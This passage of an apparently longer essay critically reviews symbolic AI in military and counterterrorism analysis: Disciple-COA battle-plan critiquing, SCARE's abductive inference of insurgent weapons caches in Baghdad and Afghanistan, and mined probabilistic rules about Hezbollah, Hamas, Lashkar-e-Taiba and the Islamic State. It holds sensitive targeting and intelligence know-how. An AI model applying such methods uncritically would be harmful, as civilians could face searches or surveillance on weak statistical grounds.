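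Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues describe Disciple-COA, George Mason University's program for criticising battle plans, in *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base*. It assessed plans against the US Army's nine principles of war, which include mass, surprise and security, and against five "tenets" such as agility. The principle of mass calls for concentrating combat power at the decisive place and time. Disciple-COA judged that one plan had a major strength in mass because the main force would attack the decisive point with a force ratio of 10.6, well above the recommended 3.0. Users could see the passage of doctrine behind each criticism and a justification at three levels of detail.

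Experts taught Disciple by working through examples instead of writing rules. To assess the security of the same plan, an expert would first ask whether an enemy reconnaissance unit was present and, since one was, whether the plan provided for destroying it. It did, which counted as a strength. For each step, Disciple proposed explanations in logic, the expert picked the correct ones, and the program generalised the step into a rule for other units and plans.

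A single example cannot show how far a rule should extend. Disciple therefore kept two sets of conditions for each rule, a narrow set covering only the original example and a broad set covering everything its vocabulary allowed. It treated a step as very likely correct if the narrow conditions held, and as plausible if only the broad ones did. It used further examples to adjust both sets.

In July 1999, experts marked the critics' answers against model answers. Correctness counted for 50 per cent, justification for 30, and sources and clarity to lay readers for 10 each, with up to 10 per cent extra for useful suggestions. Recall was the total points a system earned divided by the number of model answers. Disciple's recall was 114.69 per cent, above 100 because it also earned points for criticisms that the experts had not listed. Precision was the same points divided by the number of answers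 the system gave, and Disciple's was 81.99 per cent. The other three critics had recall of 57 to 70 per cent and precision of 57 to 76 per cent. The comparison is only approximate because the teams had built their critics for different parts of the task.

These are good results, but they measure agreement with experts and doctrine. The evaluation did not test whether plans that follow the principles of war win more often. The force ratio of 10.6 depends on the enemy company being where the sketch shows it and no stronger than expected.

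Tecuci and colleagues call Disciple-COA a research prototype. SRI got a little closer to users by connecting about half a dozen of its inference tools to Genoa, a DARPA project to help crisis analysts. The tools sometimes matched the analysts' questions only loosely. For example, an analyst considering whether an adversary was trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction could open a tool that answered whether a country could sponsor terrorism with such weapons. In the tests, a wrong answer only lowered a system's score, so nobody had to settle who would be responsible if a commander acted on one.

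### What the axioms cost

*Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* puts the programme's output at roughly 10,000 axioms a year for each team, even though the developers knew the tasks and marking criteria in advance. At that rate, one team would need a century to write a million. Disciple's knowledge base grew much faster during the 1999 evaluation, by the equivalent of 2,863 simple axioms, or 286 a day, but the work lasted only about ten days and covered a narrow subject. Teknowledge's 80,000 statements in the first year included some that automated processes had added. Chaudhri and colleagues note that there is no universal way to count axioms, so all these figures are rough guides to the effort. Language models now draft courses of action, and part of their appeal is that nobody has to write such a rule base for them.

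Reuse was supposed to bring the cost down. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reports reuse rates of 25 to 100 per cent, depending on the application and the engineer. Only about 16 per cent of SRI's second-year knowledge base came from the upper ontology, which was not designed for this task. The rate was 62 per cent when measured against SRI's own knowledge base as it stood just before the testing. A high reuse rate can therefore mean that a team mostly reused its own recent work, which may be one reason the reported range is so wide.

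Cyc provides better evidence for reuse. According to Kingston, every axiom that the Cyc team added for the damaged-road test drew on something already in Cyc. One new rule, that you must control a device to use it, covered clearing rubble, breaching a minefield and cutting into a river bank. But the two systems that reached expert level in that test were not built in Cyc.

Combining different teams' work also took time. SRI and Stanford had both written axioms about supporting someone else's action, such as a terrorist attack. A developer can represent such support as a separate kind of action or as a property of an action, and software will not treat the two as equivalent without a rule connecting them. The teams had to meet to choose one. Chaudhri and colleagues add that engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, even when the difference brings no benefit.

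### Letting experts write the rules

The engineers who wrote the axioms knew little about warfare, and most officers knew little about logic. DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, ran from about 2000 to 2003 and aimed to let subject experts build knowledge bases themselves.

An earlier trial, in August 1999, had been encouraging. Four military experts at Fort Leavenworth, an army base in Kansas, received about 16 hours of training in AI and Disciple. Each then taught the program 26 rules in about three hours, without significant help from engineers. However, they were given a model of the critiquing process to follow, so someone else had already done much of the work of breaking the problem down.

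Rapid Knowledge Formation had two main rounds of tests, the first on textbook biology and the second on courses of action. In the first, four biologists took a short course and then each used a program called SHAKEN to encode one section of a college textbook on cell biology. UT Austin's *Rapid Knowledge Formation* explains that SHAKEN's users draw concept maps, which are diagrams of linked items chosen from a library of general events and things. Another biologist judged the resulting answers mostly correct. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* calls the results significant but not conclusive. A textbook is also an unusually easy source, because its author has already organised the material and is not trying to deceive anyone.

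The military round was harder. *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, by Pool, Murray and colleagues, assessed rules that experts without training in logic had written for criticising courses of action, and found both strengths and weaknesses in the available tools. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF* (Russ, 2003) reports that the experts using one system, KRAKEN, entered only about five to seven rules each during the evaluation. It concludes that experts find inference rules hard to write and proposes that software should learn the rules from examples, which are easier to describe. The 26 rules per person at Fort Leavenworth also suggest that experts find rules hard to write, although the tools and conditions differed too much for a direct comparison.

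In *Experimental Evaluation of Subject Matter Expert-Oriented Knowledge Base Authoring Tools*, Schrag, Pool and colleagues (2022) describe a large experiment in which professional knowledge engineers worked to the same specification as subject experts, as a benchmark. They conclude that mixed teams may be the best way to build large knowledge bases, because experts and engineers can make up for each other's gaps. This is plausible, but it means continuing to pay for engineers the programme had hoped to do without.

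## SCARE: inferring where insurgents hide weapons

Abduction had done poorly at identifying hidden military sites from simulated traffic in DARPA's 1998 test. About ten years later, researchers tried it on a narrower problem, using real data from Iraq to infer where insurgents kept the explosives for their roadside bombs. Paulo Shakarian, a US Army captain who had served in Iraq, worked on this as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, with the computer scientists V.S. Subrahmanian and Maria Luisa Sapino. They called their software SCARE, short for Spatio-Cultural Abductive Reasoning Engine.

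*SCARE* (Shakarian, 2009) assumes that members of a bombing cell collect explosives from a hidden store, or cache, before each attack rather than keeping them at home. The cache can't be too close to the attack, where soldiers searching afterwards might find it, or too far away, because a long journey with explosives raises the risk of capture. It also can't be in certain places, such as a river or a coalition base.

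### The fewest hiding places that explain every attack

Shakarian, Subrahmanian and Sapino (2011), in *GAPs*, named this kind of task a geospatial abduction problem. The aim is to infer unseen locations from observed ones that are related to them in space, such as a serial killer's home from the places where victims were found. Shakarian and Subrahmanian (2012), in *Geospatial Abduction*, define it formally. The inputs are a set O of observed attacks, a minimum distance α, a maximum distance β, and a feasibility test that marks each point on the map as possible or impossible for a cache. A set of points E explains O if:

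- every point in E is feasible, and
- for every attack o in O, there is a point p in E such that α ≤ d(p, o) ≤ β, where d is the distance between them.

The definition allows some useless explanations. If any explanation exists, the set of all feasible points is also one, and a patrol using it would have to search every feasible point. SCARE therefore looks for an explanation with as few points as possible. This adds the assumption that insurgents use as few cache sites as possible, which they need not do. Shakarian acknowledges that SCARE will miss some caches for this reason.

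Here is an invented example with five attacks along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. A cache must be between 0.5 and 2 km from any attack it supplied. There are four candidate sites:

| Site | Distance to attacks 1 to 5 (km) | Attacks it could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Garage, km 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Army base, km 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 | None (not feasible) |
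| Warehouse, km 2.5 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Farm, km 5 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 5 |

The army base is at the right distance to account for four attacks, but the feasibility test rules it out. Of the remaining sites, only the garage can explain attack 1 and only the farm can explain attack 5. Together they explain all five attacks, so this pair is the smallest explanation.

This is the set cover problem, in which the goal is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. Four sites are easy to check by hand, but the researchers divided Baghdad into 67,500 squares of 100 by 100 metres, before any exclusions, and there are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to choose 14 of them. Shakarian and Subrahmanian proved that finding an explanation of a given size is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

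SCARE uses a greedy method, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The standard version repeatedly picks the site that explains the most attacks not yet explained. In the example, three sites tie with three attacks each. If the program picks the warehouse first, it still needs both the garage and the farm, so it uses three sites instead of two.

SCARE's best-performing version starts with the attack that shares possible sites with the fewest other attacks. In the example, that is attack 1 or attack 5, each of which has only one possible site, so the program finds the two-site answer. It doesn't always find the minimum number of sites, but its answer never has more than 1 + ln f times that minimum, where f is the largest number of attacks that one site could explain. With f = 3, the factor is about 2.1. This guarantee covers only the number of sites, not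 whether any of them contain weapons.

### The Baghdad test

The data came from a public map by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation. It covered the 21 months from February 2007 to November 2008 and showed attacks, arrests and cache discoveries reported in coalition press releases. All the incidents involved the "Special Groups", Shia militias that Iran armed and trained. Their characteristic weapon, a bomb designed to pierce armour, made their attacks fairly easy to recognise.

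Shakarian ruled out coalition bases and, because the militias were Shia, predominantly Sunni neighbourhoods. SCARE learned the minimum and maximum distances from the first seven months of attacks and 14 months of cache discoveries. Shakarian then gave it the attacks from months 8 to 21 and measured how far each predicted site was from the nearest cache troops found in that period. He ran one test on the whole city and another on Sadr City, a Shia stronghold. Because the program breaks ties at random, he averaged the results over 100 runs.

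| | Baghdad | Sadr City |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 27 × 25 km | 7 × 7 km |
| Attacks to explain | 73 | 40 |
| Learned distance limits | 0.60–1.98 km | 0–1.06 km |
| Predicted caches | 14 | 6 |
| Average distance to nearest found cache | 0.72 km | 0.35 km |
| Predictions within 0.5 km of a found cache | 7.4 | 5.3 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.33 km for Sadr City, but its text and results give 0.35 km. Shakarian and Subrahmanian later broke ties by choosing the site that could explain more attacks in total, and the averages fell to 0.69 and 0.28 km.

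The training and test periods for cache discoveries overlap by at least seven months. The overlap probably matters little, since SCARE learned only two numbers from the training data, but it means the test was not a pure forecast.

### How good is 0.72 kilometres?

The test could count only caches that somebody found. In Popular Science's *“SCARE” Software Predicts Insurgent Weapons Cache Locations Based on IED Attacks* (2009), Shakarian pointed out that some predictions might have been right about caches that troops never discovered. But counting only discovered caches can also make SCARE look more accurate than it is. If soldiers mostly search near recent explosions, they will mostly find caches near explosions. SCARE then learns its distance limits from those finds and is tested on more of them.

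The score also depends on the number of caches. If troops had found 25 caches scattered at random over Sadr City's 49 square kilometres, a randomly chosen point would be about 0.7 km from the nearest one, on average. With 100 caches, the average would be 0.35 km, the same as SCARE's. Real caches are not scattered at random, so this calculation doesn't show that SCARE's predictions were no better than random guesses, but it does show that a distance is hard to interpret without a comparison.

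The same problem affects the improvement from Baghdad to Sadr City. Shakarian suspects it comes from local conditions, such as street layout and a friendly population, which make one set of distance limits fit better. A simpler explanation is that the predictions and the caches were confined to a smaller area. Sadr City made up about 7 per cent of the area but had more than half of the attacks, so its caches were probably closer together.

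The smaller area doesn't seem to fully explain SCARE's better accuracy in Sadr City. Shakarian and Subrahmanian ran the standard greedy method on both areas, and its average error barely changed, from 0.79 km in Baghdad to 0.72 km in Sadr City. In Sadr City it used eight sites, while SCARE's best version used six and had half the error. Both answers explained every attack from the same premises. This gives some support for preferring fewer caches, but it comes from one district, and the researchers compared the methods on the same caches they used to report the best one's accuracy.

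A fair baseline would use the same attacks and exclusions but a much simpler way of choosing sites. Criminologists have several, and *Bayesian models in geographic profiling* (2018) mentions two that could be applied to each cluster of attacks, the centroid (the average position of a criminal's offences) and the centre of minimum distance. *Spatio-Temporal Reasoning About Agent Behavior* (Shakarian, 2011) reports that SCARE's algorithms did better than k-means clustering, a standard way to sort points into groups around central points. That comparison is useful, but comparing SCARE with random points that satisfy the same distance limits, and with the guesses of an intelligence officer who knows the district, would be more useful.

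### Caches where no cache could be

When Shakarian combined the maps, he noticed 11 Special Groups caches in neighbourhoods that the data labelled predominantly Sunni. The rule against such neighbourhoods had seemed sensible because, as Subrahmanian told Popular Science, a Shia bomber would have to hide his identity there and could not do so for long. Troops had found four of the caches in southern Ghazaliya and seven in south-eastern Dora, all between August and October 2008. Some contained copper plates for the militias' characteristic bombs, and most of those in Dora held known Iranian weapons, so a mistake about their owners was unlikely.

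The religious data dated from early 2007. Shakarian's preferred explanation is that Shia militias had since moved into these areas, perhaps because of pressure from coalition and Iraqi forces elsewhere. He rightly left the exclusions in place for the test, since changing them after seeing the answers would have made the results meaningless. But the exclusions also meant that SCARE could not have predicted any of the 11 caches. This is an example of van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" problem, because the true explanation was not among those SCARE could consider.

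An enemy who knew the rule could also exploit it by storing weapons in places the software excludes. Shakarian's dissertation, which also develops probabilistic rules about what armed groups will do and when, treats this as a game in which each side has some idea of how the other chooses sites. The insurgents place their caches to minimise the expected number of finds. The approach is reasonable, but it needs probabilities for what each side expects of the other, and those are much harder to obtain than a map of explosions.

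### Leaders and depots in Afghanistan

A second version, SCARE-S2, looked for bigger targets over a much larger area. In *Abductive Inference for Combat*, Shakarian, Nagel and colleagues (2011) applied it to Helmand and Kandahar, two provinces in southern Afghanistan, to find insurgent leaders and major weapons depots. Their data covered 203 attacks from January to June 2010 and 78 leaders or depots that NATO-led forces reported between January and September. They learned the distance limits from the reports up to April and tested the system on the remaining 100 attacks and 51 targets.

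Straight-line distance means little in mountains, so SCARE-S2 measured distance along roads. The learned distance limits were 0 and 65.88 km, a very loose constraint. The program also required that at least one tribe be present at both the attack site and the target's location. It returned regions rather than points. It grouped villages that could explain exactly the same attacks, drew the smallest rectangle around each group, and greedily chose rectangles until they accounted for all the attacks. It then discarded any region larger than 1,000 square kilometres.

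Given all 100 attacks, SCARE-S2 returned six regions, three of which contained a reported target. On average, each region covered less than 100 square kilometres and contained 4.8 villages. Shakarian and colleagues report that targets were 35 times as dense inside the regions as in the area overall.

The figure of 35 is less impressive than it sounds because the overall area includes a great deal of empty land, while the reports located every target in a village and the program built its regions around villages. (The paper gives the overall area as 24,940 square kilometres, but its stated dimensions of 580 by 430 km make it ten times larger.) The regions contained three targets in about 29 villages, compared with 51 targets in 1,604 villages overall. That is roughly three times as many targets per village, which could still save a drone crew a lot of flying.

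One of the three successes was not a prediction in the ordinary sense, because forces captured the Taliban commander in the first region on 5 May 2010 and only four of the 100 attacks had happened by the following day. The other two were more convincing. In July, troops raided a compound in the village of Makuan and found a bomb factory and a bunker full of munitions, and in August they detained a Taliban deputy commander in a third region. Shakarian and colleagues note that each of the three regions without a match was in a district where forces had reported a target without naming the village. This is weak evidence, because a district is much larger than one of these regions.

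### A near miss on the ground

To search everywhere within the average distance of 0.72 km from a predicted site, a patrol would have to cover about 1.6 square kilometres, or 163 of the 100-metre squares on SCARE's map, each about the size of an American city block. Many caches would still be outside that area because the errors in Baghdad varied widely. The search area was more manageable in Sadr City, where every prediction was within 600 metres of a found cache, but a circle of that radius still covers about 113 blocks.

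Shakarian proposed that staff could direct other intelligence sources at the predicted areas, or that a commander could guard those areas to stop insurgents from using them. He argued that guarding them would mean covering less ground, because attacks in Sadr City were up to 1.06 km from a cache, whereas SCARE's predictions were off by an average of 0.35 km. But the first figure is a maximum and the second is an average, so a cordon 0.35 km from the predicted point would leave some caches outside.

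The first use is more persuasive. Fourteen circles of 0.72 km would cover at most 3.4 per cent of the Baghdad map, and a drone or an informant could narrow the search further. A wrong prediction would only waste some surveillance, provided nobody treats the circle as evidence against the people inside it.

That proviso is crucial for households. SCARE has no information about who lives in any house, so a family comes under suspicion because of where bombs went off and because the neighbourhood was not classed as Sunni. Even when a circle contains a cache, the weapons may be in one building among thousands of homes, so if soldiers search door to door, almost every family they disturb will have no cache in their home. A prediction 300 metres from a cache counts as a good result in the test, but soldiers who break down a door at the predicted spot will have raided the wrong house. In Afghanistan,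 the three regions without a confirmed target would have contained about 14 villages, and their residents could have come under surveillance partly because of their tribe.

### What is known of its use

Shakarian and Subrahmanian state that two US Army units used SCARE to help locate caches, but give no results. In 2012, staff and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, built a version for Afghanistan called C-SCARE/A. Strasser (2012), in *Counter-IED software developed at West Point to support warfighters in Afghanistan*, reports that it combined road and tribal data with other intelligence. The team tested it alongside a combat engineer unit that investigated explosions in Afghanistan. Major Charles Levine, a mathematics instructor, deployed there to get the software to soldiers.

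The cadets told Strasser, who worked for the academy's public affairs office, that the software had succeeded but they could not give details because the work was classified. Their account is good evidence that a deployed unit tried the software. It is not evidence of how many caches the engineers found with its help, how many they would have found anyway, or how many homes soldiers searched without finding a cache.

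## Rules learned from the record of terrorist attacks

SCARE inferred where insurgents kept their weapons. V.S. Subrahmanian, who helped create it, also led research at Maryland on when armed groups would attack. Researchers recorded what a group did and what was happening around it, and a program searched this record for conditions that tended to go with each kind of attack. The program produced rules from what it found, whereas DARPA's engineers had written their axioms by hand.

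Simari, Sliva and colleagues defined the first version, called SOMA (Stochastic Opponent Modeling Agents) rules, in *A stochastic language for modeling opponent agents* (2006). A SOMA rule gives a range, from L to U, for the probability that a particular group takes action A when condition C holds.

In *Stochastic Opponent Modeling Agents*, Mannes, Michael and colleagues applied the method to Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia party and militia. Their data had one row for each year from 1982 to 2004. For each type of action, the program tried combinations of up to four conditions and kept those that made a large difference to how often the action occurred. It found, for example, that Hezbollah took hostages with a probability of 0.51 to 0.55 in years when it sought outside support and did not promote democracy.

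The program found more than 14,000 rules, but there were only 92 yes-or-no facts to explain, one for each of four types of action in each of 23 years. After Hezbollah entered Lebanese elections in 1992, kidnapping became much less likely and attacks abroad more likely, so almost anything else that changed in Lebanon around that time would seem to predict both.

ASIS International's *Calculating the Margin of Terror* (2008) reports that four defence agencies were using an online portal built on SOMA. Their use of the portal is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

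A second paper with the same main title, by Mannes, Sliva and colleagues, covers the Palestinian group Hamas from 1987 to 2004. One of its rules gives a probability of 1.0 that Hamas carries out suicide attacks in a year when it takes part in electoral politics, based on five such years. Hamas also carried out suicide attacks in six of the other 13 years, for which the paper gives a probability of 0.46. Mannes and colleagues warn against concluding that elections encourage suicide attacks, because Hamas was becoming more capable over the same period. Their warning is right, and a probability of 1.0 can mean little unless the number of cases is reported with it.

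### Lashkar-e-Taiba and the time lag

The largest study covered Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistan-based group whose gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008. In *Computational Analysis of Terrorist Groups*, Subrahmanian, Mannes and colleagues (2013) recorded more than 770 variables for each month from 1990 to 2010, drawn from news reports and other public sources. The variables included arrests, training camps, quarrels among the group's leaders and support from the Pakistani army.

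They also changed the form of the rules. One SOMA rule had given an 87.5 per cent chance of clashes with local forces in months when up to four commanders died and emigrants supported the group. But the commanders might have died in those clashes, in which case the rule would be no use for predicting clashes. The new temporal rules therefore include a delay. They state that if condition C holds in one month, the group takes action A a given number of months later with probability p. For example, when Pakistan had not banned the group and the group had strong ties to the Pakistani military, it attacked professional security forces two months later in 13 of 14 cases (92.9 per cent).

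The program generated more than 15,000 temporal rules. The researchers read through them all and published the ones they found interesting.

Some of the published rules do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Subrahmanian and colleagues say one rule shows that attacks on civilians often follow raids on the group. The rule applies when the group claimed to be a religious organisation and there were between 0 and 12 raids that month, so a month with no raids can qualify. Similar rules use 0 to 6 arrests and 0 to 10 members killed by the government. All three have a probability of 100 per cent, and each rests on ten months, quite possibly the same ten. They do not show whether raids, arrests or killings make attacks more likely. A rule about arrest warrants is better because it requires at least one warrant, and attacks on civilians came two months later in all 11 cases.

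It is also odd that the religious condition holds in only ten months, since the group claimed to be religious for virtually its whole existence. According to a footnote in the book, the researchers recorded other near-constant conditions, such as Pakistani military support, only when a major news outlet mentioned them. If they treated religion the same way, the rules may partly measure when journalists were writing about the group.

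### From correlations to policies

Subrahmanian and colleagues wanted to use the rules to choose policies as well as to predict attacks. Their algorithm searched for combinations of actions that would make the conditions for attacks false. They proved that no policy was likely to stop every type of attack, so they settled for consistent sets of conditions that covered most types.

The algorithm returned eight policies, four almost identical to the other four. All eight shared 12 recommendations. Seven were actions to take, such as promoting splits in the group, disrupting its training camps and ending Pakistani military support. Five were actions to avoid: raids, arrests, arrest warrants, killings and encouraging members to defect.

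The algorithm's recommendations are good only if the rules describe causes. The book calls the rules "correlative, not necessarily causative", because nobody can run a controlled experiment on a terrorist group. One recommendation, for example, is to keep Pakistan's ban on the group in place. The book describes Pakistan banning the group or arresting its members under international pressure after major attacks. If attacks then become rarer, the ban might be the reason, but the group might also be holding back until the pressure passes, in which case a permanent ban would achieve little.

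A more basic problem with the advice against raids and arrests is that the book contradicts itself on the findings. Its summary of the rules reports that government action tends to precede more attacks on civilians and more armed clashes, but fewer attacks on public sites and on holidays. A few pages later, its explanation of the policies reports the opposite for all four. A government would want to know which version is right before acting on the advice.

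Some of the suggested tactics would also affect people outside the group. These tactics include disrupting electricity and water in and around the group's facilities and having India threaten to reduce the flow of the Indus into Pakistan. In an interview, *We can now predict future Lashkar attacks* (Nanjappa, 2012), Subrahmanian advised agencies to combine the model with methods they already found useful. This advice is sensible, and it leaves the agencies responsible for how they use the results.

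### How to score a rule

In the 2015 study of the Islamic State described below, the researchers added a score meant to separate causes from coincidences. They built rules from atoms, which are simple statements that are true or false in a given week, such as "there was an air strike on Mosul". A rule has the form "g follows c one week later with probability p", where c is the precondition (one or more atoms) and g is the outcome.

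Here is an invented ten-week record:

| Event | Weeks in which it happened |
|---|---|
| Mortar fire | 2, 4, 5, 8 |
| Air strike | 2, 5, 7, 9 |
| Roadblock | 5, 6, 8 |
| Spike in car bombs | 3, 6, 9, 10 |

Let c be mortar fire and g a spike in car bombs. The support s is the number of weeks in which c holds:

s = 4

The probability p is the share of those weeks with g in the following week. Spikes came after the mortar fire of weeks 2, 5 and 8, but not after that of week 4:

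p = (weeks with c, and g the week after) / s = 3/4 = 0.75

The outcome's prior probability, its share of all weeks, is 4/10 = 0.4. Since 0.75 is higher than 0.4, mortar fire counts as a possible cause. (The Lashkar-e-Taiba book uses "support" differently, for the number of times that a rule came true. By that definition the support here would be 3.)

The causality score asks whether c still makes a difference when some other possible cause, c′, is also present. It compares c only with related rules, which predict the same outcome and share at least one success with it. For each related rule, the program takes the probability of g after weeks with both c and c′, and subtracts the probability of g after weeks with c′ alone. The score is the average of these differences:

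ε = average of [p(g after c and c′) − p(g after c′ without c)]

Air strikes and roadblocks are both related to mortar fire in this record. Air strikes coincided with mortar fire in weeks 2 and 5, and a spike followed both times, giving a probability of 1. They happened without mortar fire in weeks 7 and 9, and a spike followed once, giving 0.5. The difference is 0.5. Roadblocks coincided with mortar fire in weeks 5 and 8, again with a spike each time. The only roadblock without mortar fire was in week 6, and no spike followed. That difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so:

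ε = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

The evidence that mortar fire matters is weaker than it looks, because a single car-bomb spike in week 7 would have made the roadblock difference 0 instead of 1.

### The Islamic State in 30 weeks

Stanton, Thart and colleagues (2015), in *Mining for Causal Relationships*, applied this method to the Islamic State, which had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. The team, which included Shakarian, recorded 2,200 military events in Iraq and Syria from 8 June to 31 December 2014 and divided them into 30 weeks. A precondition could combine up to three of 980 atoms. The program kept a rule if its precondition held in at least three weeks and the rule's probability was both at least 0.5 and higher than the outcome's prior probability.

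The outcomes were spikes, meaning weeks in which some activity rose well above its average for the previous four weeks. Two of the 11 published rules look like this:

| | Executions rule | Air-strike rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Islamic State infantry attack in Tikrit and a spike in executions | Syrian government air strike at Damascus |
| Outcome one week later | Spike in roadside bombs | Spike in arrests by the Islamic State |
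| Probability p | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Prior probability of outcome | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Share of spikes without the precondition the week before | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Causality score ε | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The paper does not give the support for each rule, but readers can calculate it from the other scores. The first four weeks cannot contain a spike, because they have no four-week average to compare with, so 26 weeks remain. A prior of 0.19 over those 26 weeks means five spikes in roadside bombs. Two of them (40 per cent) came without the precondition, so three followed it. Since p is 1.00, a spike followed every time the precondition held, so it held in exactly three weeks, the minimum that the program allowed.

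The air-strike rule is even weaker. Stanton and colleagues report that mass arrests in their data always came after Syrian air strikes, but a prior of 0.08 means there were only two spikes in arrests. By the same arithmetic, nine of the 11 published rules are based on three weeks each and the other two on four.

They also proposed that the Islamic State may set off car bombs in Baghdad to keep Iraqi reinforcements there before it attacks elsewhere. This could be true, but the rules don't support it. In one rule, mortar fire at Baiji and an infantry attack in Balad precede a spike in infantry attacks. A second rule adds a car bomb in Baghdad to those conditions, but its scores are identical, so the addition didn't improve the prediction.

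Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that these two rules may describe the causes of a single event, probably the 2014 offensive at Baiji. If so, the rules would help explain that offensive but would be poor at predicting later ones.

### How many perfect rules would chance produce?

Suppose a spike follows 20 per cent of weeks at random, and a precondition has nothing to do with spikes. If the precondition holds in three of the weeks, the chance that a spike follows all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Among 10,000 such preconditions, about 80 would have a probability of 1.0 by luck. About 1,040 would reach at least two out of three, enough to pass the study's threshold of 0.5.

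This calculation assumes that whether a spike follows one week is independent of whether a spike follows another. With exactly five spikes in 26 weeks, a spike after one of a precondition's weeks leaves fewer to follow its other weeks, and the expected number of perfect rules falls from 80 to about 38. Other departures from independence can raise the number. For example, mortar fire, executions and bombings may all increase during a month-long offensive without any of them causing the others.

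Preconditions also overlap. If an attack in Tikrit and a spike in executions both occur in three weeks that match the predicted outcome by chance, dozens of other combinations involving the same events may match it too. A researcher may then mistake these related chance findings for many independent confirmations.

The search was large enough that some rules could have fit the record by chance. By the paper's upper estimate, the program examined about 1.3 million combinations. It compared the executions rule with 1,180 related rules to calculate its causality score, so well over a thousand rules had passed the filter for an outcome that happened five times.

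The causality score does not correct for this, because it uses the same few weeks as the original search. It is useful for spotting a precondition that merely accompanies some other recorded event, but a rule that fits by chance will tend to score well. If p is 1.0, a spike follows every week with c, so the first number in every comparison is 1. The executions rule accounts for three of the five spikes, so at most two can follow weeks without its precondition. The second number will therefore usually be small, and the score will be close to 1 whether the rule reflects a cause or a coincidence.

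A better check would be to shuffle the spikes among the weeks at random, repeat the whole search many times, and count the perfect rules that appear. If the shuffled records produced about as many as the real record, there would be little reason to believe any of the rules. Testing the rules on data from 2015 would be better still. Stanton and colleagues report neither check, though they describe their approach as useful for military decisions and policy.

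### Forecasts of later events

The Maryland researchers did make some forecasts. Subrahmanian and colleagues write that the April 2008 paper on Hezbollah predicted how the group would behave in early 2009, before Lebanon's elections. A reporter for Beirut's Daily Star and a Lebanese political scientist were sceptical, but according to the book, Hezbollah behaved "exactly as predicted", despite knowing about the forecast.

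The paper doesn't mention 2009, but it found that Hezbollah usually refrained from attacks abroad in election years, so the forecast for that year was presumably that it would do so again. In January 2009 someone fired rockets from Lebanon into Israel. TerrorWonk (2009), a blog by one of the paper's co-authors, responded under the heading "The Model Holds". Whether the model held depended on who had fired the rockets. In December 2009, TerrorWonk carried an article crediting the model with predicting the quiet on the border.

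This is weak evidence for the model. There had been no new war since the summer of 2006, so anyone who expected the quiet to continue would have made the same prediction. It is also a single forecast from a set of 14,000 rules.

Subrahmanian told Nanjappa that broad predictions of Lashkar-e-Taiba's attack trends, made about 15 months earlier, had been over 80 per cent accurate. He said the accuracy of future predictions "remains to be seen", and the model could not predict where attacks would happen. The 80 per cent figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If the group attacked security forces in four months out of five, someone who predicted an attack every month would also be right 80 per cent of the time.

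Specialists contributed to the book. Stephen Tankel, who wrote the first book on Lashkar-e-Taiba, commented on drafts in detail, and Animesh Roul supplied corrections and references. Such readers can catch errors in the history and judge whether a rule is plausible, but testing whether it predicts anything requires comparing it with later events.

### The case for rules that people can read

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for learning rules instead of training an opaque predictor. No analyst can compare 770 variables over 20 years unaided, and analysts may overlook patterns that don't fit their theories. A program searches without favouring a theory and returns rules that an analyst can dispute. Someone who knows Pakistan can point out that one condition in the rule about bans and military ties is badly measured, or that the relationship has changed since 2010. An analyst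 has much less to dispute if a neural network gives only an 88 per cent chance of an attack.

People can also use readable rules to decide what to watch. If attacks on security forces tend to come two months after some condition, commanders have time to strengthen their defences. Doing so can be worthwhile even if the condition only predicts the attacks and does not cause them. A mistaken warning leads to some overtime and inconvenience, which is far less harmful than mistakenly cutting off a town's water.

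The errors described above support this argument. Anyone can see that "0 to 12 raids" includes zero, and Mannes and colleagues could see that their perfect rule about Hamas rested on five years. A similar flaw in a large statistical model might be hard to find among millions of numbers.

But readable rules also make it easy to invent explanations. Stanton and colleagues suggest that the Islamic State made mass arrests after Syrian air strikes because accurate bombing made it suspect spies. That is plausible, but if arrests had fallen instead, one could have said that fighters were too busy hiding from the aircraft to round people up. A military expert can find a plausible explanation for almost any rule, so having one adds little evidence for a pattern seen twice.

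For now, the rules are more useful for suggesting questions than for answering them. For example, an analyst could take the executions rule, look up what happened in each of the three weeks, and ask whether the same people ordered the executions and the bombings.

### PyReason

Shakarian's later group at Arizona State University built *PyReason* (Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues, 2023), a free, general tool for reasoning with rules of this kind. It applies rules with time delays to networks of people, companies or other objects. Each statement has a lower and an upper bound between 0 and 1. The interval [1, 1] means true, [0, 0] means false, and [0, 1] means that nothing is known.

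PyReason does not make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the data as false. If no newspaper reported an arrest in a given month, "there was an arrest" starts at [0, 1], meaning unknown. This would help with records like those on Lashkar-e-Taiba, which depended on press coverage. When rules lead to contradictory bounds, PyReason resets the statement to [0, 1] and shows where the conflict arose. It also produces a trace of the rules behind its conclusions.

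Aditya and colleagues tested PyReason on a supply-chain network with 10,000 objects and a social network with 1.6 million, using rules that people had written. They found that running time and memory use grew more slowly than the network, but they did not test whether the conclusions were true. *Machine Learning Model Integration with Open World Temporal Logic for Process Automation* (2025) later combined PyReason with machine-learning models.

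PyReason still needs someone to supply accurate rules. If an analyst entered the executions rule as certain, the trace of any prediction based on it would lead back to the rule, but would not show that the rule rested on three weeks in 2014 unless someone had stored that number with it.

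## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

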